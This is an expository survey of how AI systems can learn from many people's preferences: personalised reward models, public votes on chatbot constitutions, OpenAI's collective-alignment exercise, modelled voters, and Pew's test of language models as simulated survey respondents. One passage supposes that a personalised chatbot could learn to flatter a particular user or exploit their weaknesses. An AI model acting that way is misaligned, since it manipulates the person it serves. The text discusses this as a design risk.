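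A user embedding is a list of numbers that represents a person's preferences, with similar users given similar numbers. Low-rank reward modelling (LoRe) treats each person's reward as a mixture of a few shared reward functions. Variational preference learning (VPL) uses a person's past choices to estimate a distribution over their possible preferences, which is in effect a form of partial pooling.

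*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses reward models that share features across users but give each user separate weights. It also analyses sorting users into groups, which requires fewer models. A model for each user is noisy because it is learned from few choices, while a model for each group ignores the differences within it. For a new user, the system can keep the shared features fixed and learn only the weights.

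The shared features must already include whatever the new user cares about. If nobody in the training data had cared about humour, their choices would have shown little about which answers were funny. Park and colleagues therefore assume that the original users' weights are diverse enough to cover every feature. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves that a version of this condition is necessary and sufficient for learning as efficiently as possible. Together, the users' weights must cover every feature that could change which answer is best for someone. If they do, a simple algorithm's total loss from giving worse answers than it could have stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs; otherwise, the loss keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

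Failing to meet the condition need not be disastrous, because a logarithm only doubles between a thousand interactions and a million. The proof also assumes that every user has a clear favourite answer and that the shared features describe everyone's preferences correctly. Still, it gives a reason to value disagreement between users, which a pooled reward model treats as noise but a personal one needs in order to learn the features.

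Personal models also reduce the incentive to mislead. With a shared reward model, a rater can exaggerate their preferences to gain influence. If raters' choices mainly affected their own chatbot, exaggerating would mostly give them worse answers. For shared models, Park and colleagues propose letting raters report how strongly they favour each answer and charging them so that honesty is their best strategy.

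### How well personal models predict real choices

*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares several reward models on real people's choices between chatbot answers. One dataset, PRISM, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and the other, Arena, comes from a public website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. All the test users and conversations were new to the models. The paper's own method, also called EpiPersona, is meant to separate a user's lasting traits from what they want in a particular conversation. The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly with a smaller and a larger underlying network. Guessing would score 50%.

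| Method | PRISM, smaller | PRISM, larger | Arena, smaller | Arena, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 56.6 | 57.1 | 51.9 | 54.1 |
| LoRe | 53.6 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 52.5 |
| VPL | 58.3 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 54.9 |
| EpiPersona | 60.2 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 57.5 |

The gains from personalisation are small, and LoRe did worse than the pooled model on PRISM. The margins of error are just under 2 points for PRISM and between 5 and 6 for Arena, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The team that made the comparison also has its own method to promote. Kang calls the evidence mixed. LoRe's developers reported better results for it, while other researchers have found that pooled models often match or beat personal ones.

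In a separate test on the same datasets, a much larger language model with no information about the user predicted 56% of choices on PRISM and 64% on Arena. So on Arena, general knowledge of what makes a good answer may help predict choices more than a small network's knowledge of the user. People's choices may also be hard to predict because they are inconsistent. Without knowing how often people would repeat their choices, we can't say how much better than 60% a perfect personal model could do.

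Inferring what a person wants is difficult partly because it changes from one conversation to another. For example, someone who prefers short answers at work may not want them when discussing a bereavement. When a new conversation had little in common with the user's earlier ones, EpiPersona's accuracy fell by about 4 points, while two methods that summarise a user's preferences in words lost 14 and 18 points.

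Collecting enough choices from each user is another obstacle. A developer could have a language model guess most of them, but guesses that are good on average can still be badly wrong for some users. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding whose real choices to collect. It can give priority to people for whom the guesses seem poor, and to any group the developer considers especially important. With real choices for 20% of comparisons and guesses for the rest, the trained models closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive performance between using only guesses and using only true choices. The users in this test were role-played characters with synthetic preferences, so the share of real choices needed could be quite different with real people.

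### Choosing who gets a kidney

Simple models can do surprisingly well when a few facts describe each option. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used data from 132 people who had each made 40 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The descriptions gave each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The researchers pooled everyone's first 30 choices, fitted models to them, and tested the models on each person's last ten.

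| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Four language models with no further training | 54–58% |
| The same language models, trained on the choices | 69–77% |
| Small neural network | 77% |
| Decision tree | 78% |

A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether one patient is much older than the other. It did slightly better than the best trained language model and about 20 points better than any of the untrained ones. Dickerson and colleagues also tried prompting language models with examples of one person's choices, but report that this failed to recover individual preferences.

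The language models in the table are small by current standards, but some larger ones also prioritised patients differently from people. In a related experiment, people generally put age ahead of drinking habits, while GPT-4o did the reverse. DeepSeek's models always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes chose the older one if the younger drank heavily and had a serious illness. A model can reflect people's preferences for younger patients and for those who drink less, but still get the trade-off between the two wrong.

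Pooling probably works here because people mostly agree. In another set of 14 kidney choices, always predicting the majority's choice would have been right 83% of the time. An individual model could still help with the remaining 17%. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) fits a separate model to each participant in two similar studies, with 15 and 40 people, on the grounds that moral judgements vary substantially between individuals.

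People are also sometimes undecided. When Dickerson and colleagues let participants flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, the trained language models learned to flip coins too, but mostly at the wrong times. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Indecision also matters for a pooled reward model, because a small difference in score can mean either that everyone is torn or that people firmly disagree.

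A chatbot can give Maya and Omar different answers, but a hospital can give a kidney to only one patient, so it can't allocate the organ according to each person's own priorities. Decisions like this need a collective rule. Individual models can improve the information that goes into the rule, but they can't replace it, however accurate they are.

### Personal answers and shared standards

Gârbacea argues that chatbots, at least, should learn individual preferences. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a chatbot trained on their pooled ratings will be direct with everyone. Someone who is also in the minority on formality, detail and style will get answers that don't suit them in any of these ways. Most raters have been English-speaking, Western and educated, so pooling often serves people from other backgrounds worst.

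Gârbacea also claims that personalisation helps these users without making answers worse for anyone else, citing gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models. But the results on PRISM and Arena are much weaker, and Gârbacea overlooks the harm from noisy estimates. A user with typical tastes may get worse answers from a model based on ten of their own choices than from one based on everyone's.

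The main argument for a shared model is that everyone can know what to expect from it. Users get equal treatment, and when an auditor finds a fault, the finding applies to every user. With a billion personal versions, a regulator might never see the one that gave dangerous advice. A shared model also can't learn to flatter a particular user or exploit their weaknesses, since it has no record of them beyond the conversation.

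Gârbacea replies that a chatbot can adapt to its users within fixed limits, which the paper calls bounded personalisation.

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Adapt to the user | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Adapt only with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable people, emotionally charged situations |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, refusal to spread misinformation or harm others |

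The table follows the principle that a chatbot may adapt what mainly affects the user, but not what affects other people or the truth. This is sensible for tone and length, but less helpful for Aisha, the teenager recovering from anorexia, whose question about losing weight belongs in both of the lower rows. Giving everyone the same safety information would fail her. The standard that a chatbot must not give advice likely to harm the person asking should stay the same for everyone, but applying it requires knowing something about that person.

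An auditor would then need to test the chatbot with many different user profiles, as Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues did with Aisha's, because the overall results can be right even when the model is wrong about each group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reversed the two figures would still correctly predict that half of the whole population prefers A. Conversely, a chatbot that serves every tested user well may still neglect views that none of them hold.

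Emphasis is also hard to place in the table. Two answers about a tax rise can both be accurate and still leave their readers with opposite impressions. If a chatbot learns which true statements each user likes to hear, its users may end up with fewer facts in common. Gârbacea acknowledges this danger but argues that pooled training has its own dangers, citing a finding that essays taking a neutral position on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after people had used language models extensively. Pooling could have caused that rise, but so could developers telling chatbots to avoid taking sides.

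Gârbacea wants the public to decide, through transparent deliberation, which chatbot behaviours may adapt to each user and which must stay the same. Those limits would apply to everyone, including people who voted against them, so even a fully personalised chatbot would depend on some way of combining people's preferences.

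## Asking the public: collective rules and modelled voters

Gârbacea proposes that the public set a chatbot's limits, which requires turning many people's views into guidance for one system. A developer can ask people to propose and judge general rules, then train the system on the rules they support. Or it can model each participant's preferences and have the models vote on each new case, so nobody has to write a rule.

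### Voting on a chatbot's rules

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults how an AI chatbot should behave. Huang, Liao and colleagues trained a chatbot on the answers (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They used constitutional AI, a method in which a language model, instead of human raters, picks the better of two responses according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. The chatbot is trained on these choices, so changing the principles changes what it learns.

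The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region, but the researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants voted on short statements through Polis, an online platform, and could add their own after 30 votes. They proposed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that a constitution can't meet, such as reporting crimes.

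Polis then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the same share for the other group. The table shows two invented statements, with the first group twice as large as the second.

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
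| X | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| Y | 98% | 60% | 85% | 0.59 |

The cut-off was 0.723, so X would have become a principle and Y would not, even though they had almost equal support overall. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off to give the public's constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful."

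A law paper, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers the objection, because either group, however small, can block a statement by rejecting it. But the scoring protects only groups that the software detects. If 30 people with an unusual religious objection fell within the larger group, their unanimous opposition would lower that group's agreement by less than 5 points.

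About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people, and one of its principles closely followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models scored within half a point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but slightly favoured Anthropic's for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

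The public's model also matched Americans' political opinions less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. People may want a chatbot to be impartial more than they want it to agree with them, in which case a model that imitated their opinions would go against their wishes.

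These tests don't show whether the model follows each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for a specific principle in a constitution. Participants also didn't say which principle should take priority when two conflict, so that was left to the model.

### Testing a company's rules against people's choices

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, and had them judge specific answers rather than general rules. Each participant saw 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their ranking. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

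People agreed with the language model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is an imperfect measure of support for the written rules, because the model had already been trained on data about human preferences and may have relied on that training where the rules were vague.

OpenAI's staff and a language model separately looked for rule changes that would reduce the disagreements, and OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary of the exercise by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it didn't.

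| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI has developed safeguards |

The adopted change clarified an existing rule, while the other two would have loosened restrictions.

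The same participants had also rated criteria for a good answer to each request, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned about 15,000 of these criteria into a way of scoring answers. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the criteria included citing evidence from trials and giving both sides. In a follow-up with 982 people, 297 of them new, the scores correctly predicted a little over 60% of individuals' choices between two answers. They predicted the group's average ranking better, ordering about 75% of pairs correctly, probably because individual quirks partly cancel out in an average.

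To combine the criteria into one score, Hitzig and colleagues weighted each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average therefore had a weight of 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion rated 10 by its author alone. They present the scores as a research tool and acknowledge that other ways of combining the ratings would favour different people. They don't report any changes to the Model Spec.

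### When people agree on a word

General rules can win wide support because people read them differently. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analyses how 1,500 people described, in their own words, how an AI model should behave. The descriptions come from PRISM, the dataset used above to test personal reward models. Almost half (49%) asked for truthfulness, and no more than a quarter asked for any other value. Many simply asked for facts, but those who elaborated meant different things by it. Some wanted claims backed by reliable sources or expert consensus. Others wanted every side presented so that they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect.

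People could all vote for a statement that "the AI should be truthful" and might still disagree about an answer on vaccine safety. One PRISM participant dismissed accurate answers about Covid vaccines as propaganda. Asking people about specific answers, as OpenAI did, reveals such disagreements, but someone must then decide what general rule their judgements support, which OpenAI says is not an exact science.

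People openly disagreed about some other values. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI model should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what it may say, 65% were in favour and 23% were against.

The 49% is the share of people who thought to mention truthfulness in a few sentences, and others may have taken it for granted. The wording of the question also affected the answers. It gave professional help and storytelling as examples of situations in which an AI model might behave differently, and many people then drew that distinction. Huang and colleagues started their vote with 21 statements of their own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. They doubt that this made much difference, since 275 statements eventually went to a vote. But in their pilots without examples, people were often confused and made proposals outside the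 scope of the exercise. Hitzig and colleagues gave participants six ready-made criteria for each request, and warn that these may have influenced what people wrote.

Results also depend on who takes part. In the PRISM answers, people with a postgraduate degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness, after allowing for some other differences. A sample with too many of them could therefore lead to a blunter chatbot. PRISM's participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and OpenAI's had to read English, so neither sample represents the world's population.

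### Models that vote for people

Public votes on rules are too slow for a service that makes many decisions a day. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) defines virtual democracy as feeding predicted preferences into a voting rule. This approach needs people's time only at the start, when each participant judges some example cases. The system then fits a model to each participant's judgements. When a new case comes up, each model predicts what its participant would choose, and the voting rule combines the predictions.

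Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried this with a service that transports donated food and has to decide where each donation goes. Sending food to the nearest charity saves time, but another charity may need it more. Suppose charity A scores 8 for need and 2 for closeness, while charity B scores 4 for need and 7 for closeness. Suppose also that three participants' models weight need and closeness differently, with the two weights in each model adding up to 1.

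| Participant | Weight on need | Weight on closeness | A's score | B's score | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.2 | A |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.2 | A |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 6.7 | B |
| Average of the three | 0.43 | 0.57 | 4.6 | 5.7 | – |

Charity A wins the vote by two to one. Averaging everyone's weights into a single model, a common shortcut, would send the food to B because the third participant's preference is much stronger. Averaging takes account of strength only by assuming that a point means the same to everyone. With more than two charities, the voting rule could also change the winner, as the Borda count did with pooled comparisons.

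Participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs, according to a summary of *WeBuildAI*. The process also made food distribution fairer and helped Lee and colleagues find inconsistencies in how the organisation's staff made decisions. Confidence in a model doesn't show that it predicts well, but people who can inspect their own model have a chance to correct it.

### When errors cancel

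Models of individual voters can be quite inaccurate and still produce the right result when their predictions are added up. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people prefer option A and 400 prefer B, and each person's model has a 75% chance of predicting their vote correctly. If the errors are independent, the expected vote for A is 0.75 × 600 + 0.25 × 400 = 550. Chance would typically shift this by only about 14 votes, so A would almost always win.

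| | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| True preferences | 600 | 400 |
| Models with independent errors | About 550 | About 450 |
| Models that all err towards B | 350 | 650 |

In the bottom row, the models are also right about 750 people, but all 250 errors concern people who prefer A. This could happen if A's main advantage were something the models didn't measure. Adding participants makes independent errors matter less, but it has no effect on errors that all fall on A's supporters. Independent errors still shrink A's lead from 200 votes to about 100. With 25 participants split in the same proportions, A would win only seven times in ten.

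Partial pooling can also introduce a shared error. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by one unit and 40% prefer B by one unit, and the data on each person are so noisy that their own answers get a weight of 0.2. Models that used only each person's own answers would give A about 54% of the vote. Partial pooling would give A about 68%, because it pulls everyone's estimate towards the average, which favours A. The two methods would predict individual votes almost equally well (70% and 71% correct), but the first would understate A's majority and the second would overstate it.

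Online consultations already face this problem, because most participants vote on only some of the statements and platforms increasingly predict the missing votes. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, tested prediction methods on four consultations with more than 90,000 participants and a million votes. Methods that predicted individuals' votes with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of opinion. A platform should therefore check its predictions against the group's known votes as well as against each person's.

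Predicted votes can still be useful when data are scarce. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) trained language models on volunteers' choices between policy proposals. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample gave a better estimate of the population's preferences than the sample alone. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes using models to vote on behalf of absent people, based on the options those people approved in the past. But people who miss many votes leave less evidence of what they want.

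Sometimes each person provides too little data to fit a useful individual model. In the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, each person made only 13 comparisons. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* therefore fits one model to each country and uses each model as a voter.

### A few statements for a whole population

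A vote can choose only among the options on the ballot. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write new options. People first describe their views in their own words. The model then predicts how well a given statement would capture a person's view, and writes statements that suit as many people as possible.

To represent 100 people with five statements, for example, the process finds the 20 people who would rate each candidate statement highest and scores the statement by the lowest of those 20 ratings. It assigns the top-scoring statement to its 20 supporters, sets them aside, and repeats the search with the remaining people until everyone has a statement.

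This process guarantees that, among any 20 people who would all rate the same statement at 7 or higher, at least one is assigned a statement they rate at 7 or higher. When the process first assigns a statement to one of the 20, their shared statement is still available, and all 20 would rate it at least 7. The process chooses a different statement only if that statement's 20 supporters also rate it at least 7, and the person just assigned is one of those supporters.

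The guarantee protects groups rather than individuals, so the other 19 could still be unhappy with their statements. It also assumes that the language model predicts people's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. Fish and colleagues therefore tested the process on abortion policy, where a single consensus statement would leave many people out. They used the views of 100 US residents to produce five statements, then matched these to equal groups from a new sample of 100. Of the new participants, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented.

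Those ratings are for the one statement each person was matched with, and the same person might strongly oppose the other four. The method can show a developer the main views and roughly how common each one is. But a chatbot that needs a single rule on abortion can't follow five conflicting statements, so someone still has to choose one or find a compromise.

### Whether a company has to listen

OpenAI makes that decision internally. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change, and that staff from across the company approve the final version. Public feedback has led to many changes, but nothing obliges the company to accept it.

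There is a reasonable case for some discretion. Participants judged one answer at a time, and someone who likes a persuasive political message may not have considered the effect of a campaign sending millions of them, each tailored to its reader. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* still rules out individualised campaign messages for distribution, even when a person reviews them first. Most people might support that ban if they were asked about its effect on elections. Many of the people affected by such messages also never use the chatbot.

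Public input matters most when it conflicts with what a company already wants, and a company that is free to reject that input can adopt only the convenient parts. OpenAI also chose which requests participants saw and how to interpret their answers, and it acknowledges that it never asked them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Asking them would have been a simple way to check its interpretation, even if the company had still made the final decisions.

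## Reading public opinion from the written record: language models as respondents

People have written a great deal about what they want, so a developer can look for evidence without asking anyone. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that machines can learn human preferences from the written record, since so much of it describes people doing things and other people reacting. The record also contains people's judgments of their own choices, which data on behaviour lacks. Pension records can't show whether a worker regrets not signing up, but many people have written that they wish they had started saving earlier. Such remarks can supply some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for.

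A language model learns from this record by predicting each word from the words before it. To predict well, it has to learn how what people say varies with who they are. For example, the likely next words after "I'm a retired farmer from Kansas, and I think the new gun law is" would change if the speaker were a student from Boston. Researchers try to recover this population-level information with simulated respondents, which are language models prompted to answer questions as a described person would.

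### From what people write to what they want

The people who write the most aren't a random sample of the population. Polling organisations weight their results so that each group counts in proportion to its size, but nobody does this for the text that language models learn from. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* that this text over-represents some populations and under-represents others.

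Even people who write a lot leave out most of their lives. Someone furious about a new law is more likely to post about it than someone who half approves, and hardly anyone records an ordinary night's sleep. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) mentions a Korean study that simulated people who had given in-depth interviews. The simulation reproduced some of their opinions but not their personal experiences.

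Comparing simulated answers with real surveys can show how much the first two problems matter, but even a complete record of everyone's opinions wouldn't determine what an AI system should do about them.

### Silicon samples and the models' own opinions

Argyle and colleagues introduced "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave a language model short descriptions of real participants in American surveys and had it answer as each of them. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the answers reproduced patterns of attitudes in the real data, including data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey.

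In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) studied whose opinions a model expresses when the prompt doesn't describe anyone. They compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. Models trained only to predict text came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models with further training on human ratings came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. A chatbot's slant therefore comes partly from the written record and, it seems, partly from the training on human ratings that makes it helpful.

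Describing someone in the prompt doesn't reliably correct the slant. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) tested two models on more than 70,000 answers from the American part of the World Values Survey. Adding several personal attributes to the prompt didn't clearly improve the models' answers overall and often made them less accurate. Answers to most questions hardly changed, while a few questions and some underrepresented groups accounted for much of the distortion.

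### The Pew study

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a much more detailed test, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* Pew repeated three of its surveys, from January, March and April 2026, with simulated respondents and compared their answers with those of 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 human respondents to the originals, respectively.

Pew built a digital twin of each person. The profile included age, race, income, county, religious attendance and past votes, along with 71 answers and other details from a 2025 survey of political attitudes. It also had a short commentary by GPT-5.1 on what the profile implied. The twin answered one question at a time, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The questions were in the same order as for the real person, and in Spanish if that person had taken the survey in Spanish. Pew then weighted the results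 as it would for a real survey.

Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated percentages were off by an average of 12 points, and on about 28% of questions the error was above 15 points. On a question about sleep, for example, the twins' answers implied that 69% of Americans sleep five to six hours a night and 31% sleep seven to nine, while the real figures were 39% and 54%. The average error across all four answers to that question, including the two rarer ones, was 15 points.

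Pew found the largest errors for Republicans (about 16 points) and Black adults (about 15). Estimates were also poor for people who rarely or never go online, as we would expect if the errors arose because some groups write less than others. But Republicans write a lot, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The twins made Republicans too partisan on some questions and not partisan enough on others. In *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions*, another part of the study, 93% of simulated Republicans approved of American strikes on Iran, compared with 67% of real ones. But only 35% of simulated Republicans thought it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces, compared with 67% of real ones. Shifting every Republican estimate in the same direction would therefore have improved one answer and made the other worse.

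The twins also missed changes in opinion. Real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, but the simulated figure was 46% both times. Earlier polling on a question didn't guarantee accuracy, since the average error was also 12 points on the more than 120 questions that had appeared in previous Pew surveys.

### How disagreement disappears

Simulated opinion was far more uniform than real opinion. Pew gives these examples.

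| Answer | Real adults | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| China gains more than the US from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| China's influence has been getting stronger | 62% | 100% |
| India's influence has been getting stronger | 30% | 88% |
| Have trouble falling asleep "some days" or "rarely" | 69% | 98% |
| Have visited ten or more foreign countries | 13% | 1% |

On 47% of questions, there was at least one answer that no simulated respondent chose. In the real surveys, every answer was chosen by at least one person.

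One likely cause is that each twin had to give a single answer. Only 42% of Americans said that China gains more from trade, but this was the most popular answer. If it was also the most likely answer for almost every individual, a model that always gave the most likely answer would produce a figure close to 98%, even if it could estimate the real split well.

An experiment by the survey platform Prolific, reported in Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, supports this explanation. Prolific surveyed 996 Americans and tried several ways of reproducing the results with a language model. Simulating each person from demographic details gave about three times the error of asking the model how the public as a whole would answer. Having each simulated person give a probability for every answer, instead of choosing one, cut the error by 35%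 to 48%. No method was as accurate as surveying a second group of real people.

Always giving the most likely answer can't explain all of the twins' errors. Most Americans sleep seven to nine hours, so doing that would have overestimated the share who do, but the twins underestimated it.

### Two models, two publics

Pew ran the January survey with both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison produced two quite different pictures of the country.

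| Opinion | Real people | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| Most big issues have clear solutions | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Strongly approve of Trump (his 2024 voters only) | 65% | 46% | 88% |
| Average error over the whole survey, in points | – | 11.4 | 13.3 |

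Claude tended to choose middling answers such as "somewhat", while GPT-5.1 favoured the ends of the scale. The two models got almost entirely different questions nearly right, and neither was particularly strong on any topic. Without the real results, a researcher could not have known which model's answer to a given question was more accurate.

More capable models have come out since, and Pew accepts that they could do better. But Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), who ran four experiments for the polling firm Verasight, report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that newer models and more information about each person sometimes made the answers worse.

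### Why more simulated respondents don't help

Once a simulation is running, it is tempting to improve it by adding respondents. But as with models that vote for people, larger numbers can't remove an error they all share. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) apply this point to surveys in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* If the average simulated answer differs from the average real one by b, the typical error with k simulated respondents is

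√(b² + s²/k)

where s² is the variance of a single simulated answer. Adding respondents shrinks only the second term. In one of their examples, the true share answering yes is 40% and the simulated share is 60%, so b is 20 points. The table gives the typical errors that follow.

| Respondents | Error with real people | Error with simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 points | 28 points |
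| 100 | 4.9 points | 20.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 20.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 20.0 points |

Here, an unlimited number of simulated respondents would be no more accurate than six real people. The usual margin of error would also be misleading, because it accounts only for chance. With 1,000 simulated respondents, a pollster would report 60%, plus or minus 3 points, when the true figure was 40%.

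When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Extra simulated respondents may not add much variety. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), 500 simulated respondents, each described by four attributes, produced only 57 to 120 distinct prompts, and repeating a prompt gave nearly the same answer every time.

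Weighting can't remove the bias either. It can correct a sample with too few Republicans, but not one in which the simulated Republicans all give the wrong answer.

Huang, Wu and Wang propose measuring the bias on similar questions that real people have already answered. Their method finds the largest number of simulated answers a researcher can use before the reported ranges miss the truth too often. From this they estimate how many real people would provide as much information as the model. On Pew's opinion questions, the best of eight models, GPT-4o, provided about as much information as 58 people. A yes-or-no poll of that size has a margin of error of about 13 points. For predicting pupils' answers to school mathematics questions, no model provided more information than about 20 people.

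### Where simulated respondents do better

Pew says that estimates for whole groups are generally more accurate than totals built from individual twins. It used twins because they let researchers see where a model goes wrong and compare any groups they like. A company that needed only national totals could probably do better than Pew's 12 points.

Suh and colleagues had some success by fine-tuning language models, which means training them further, on real survey results. They used 3,229 questions from Pew's surveys and the answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners or Democrats. For each question and group, the model predicted the share of people giving each answer, and training penalised it by

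Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the real share for an answer, q is the predicted share, and the sum runs over all the answers. This strongly discourages false unanimity. Suppose that 42% of a group say China gains more from trade and 58% give another answer. A prediction of 98% incurs a penalty of 1.60, while a prediction of 50% incurs only 0.013.

The researchers then tested the models on questions not used in training. They measured how much of the predicted distribution of answers would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match the real distribution.

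| Method | Distance on other Pew questions | Distance on a different organisation's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best model with prompting alone | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

In a smaller model, fine-tuning closed between 38% and 54% of the gap between the prompted model's answers and real people's answers for each of the 22 groups. It worked about as well for age groups that weren't in the training data. After fine-tuning, changing the level of education named in the prompt shifted the model's answers in the way real opinions differ, which it hadn't done before.

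The fine-tuned models were still about three times as far from the real answers as another human sample would be. Suh and colleagues also leave open how well the models would track changing opinions. Fine-tuning on new surveys might help, but as Morris and colleagues point out, that means paying for the surveys the simulation was meant to replace.

Another favourable result comes from a method that PyMC Labs, a consultancy, worked on with Colgate-Palmolive. Simulated customers describe their reaction to a product in words, and software converts the words into a rating. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports a test on 57 surveys of personal-care products with 9,300 real responses. The method reached about 90% of the reliability that people's own answers would show in a repeat survey. But the task was to rank the products by how much people wanted to buy them, so a method that overrated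 every product by 10 points could still get a perfect score. Pew's measure would count the full 10 points as error.

Simulated respondents also do well on questions that pollsters routinely ask. Morris and colleagues built the strongest system they could, using census records, about 15,000 real interviews and probabilities instead of single answers. It came within 2.1 points of real polls on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress, but missed by 12.8 points on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela. Errors within the parties were also larger than the national totals showed, averaging 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. Unlike Pew's twins on Iran, these simulated partisans were too evenly split.

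Researchers can test simulated polls against election results. In 14 Senate races in 2026, simulated polls had a typical error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for averages of ordinary polls, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* The simulated polls were less accurate, but the result is not hopeless for a method that needs no new interviews. Verasight and Prolific both make money from surveys of real people, so they have an interest in these comparisons, as PyMC Labs does in its own method.

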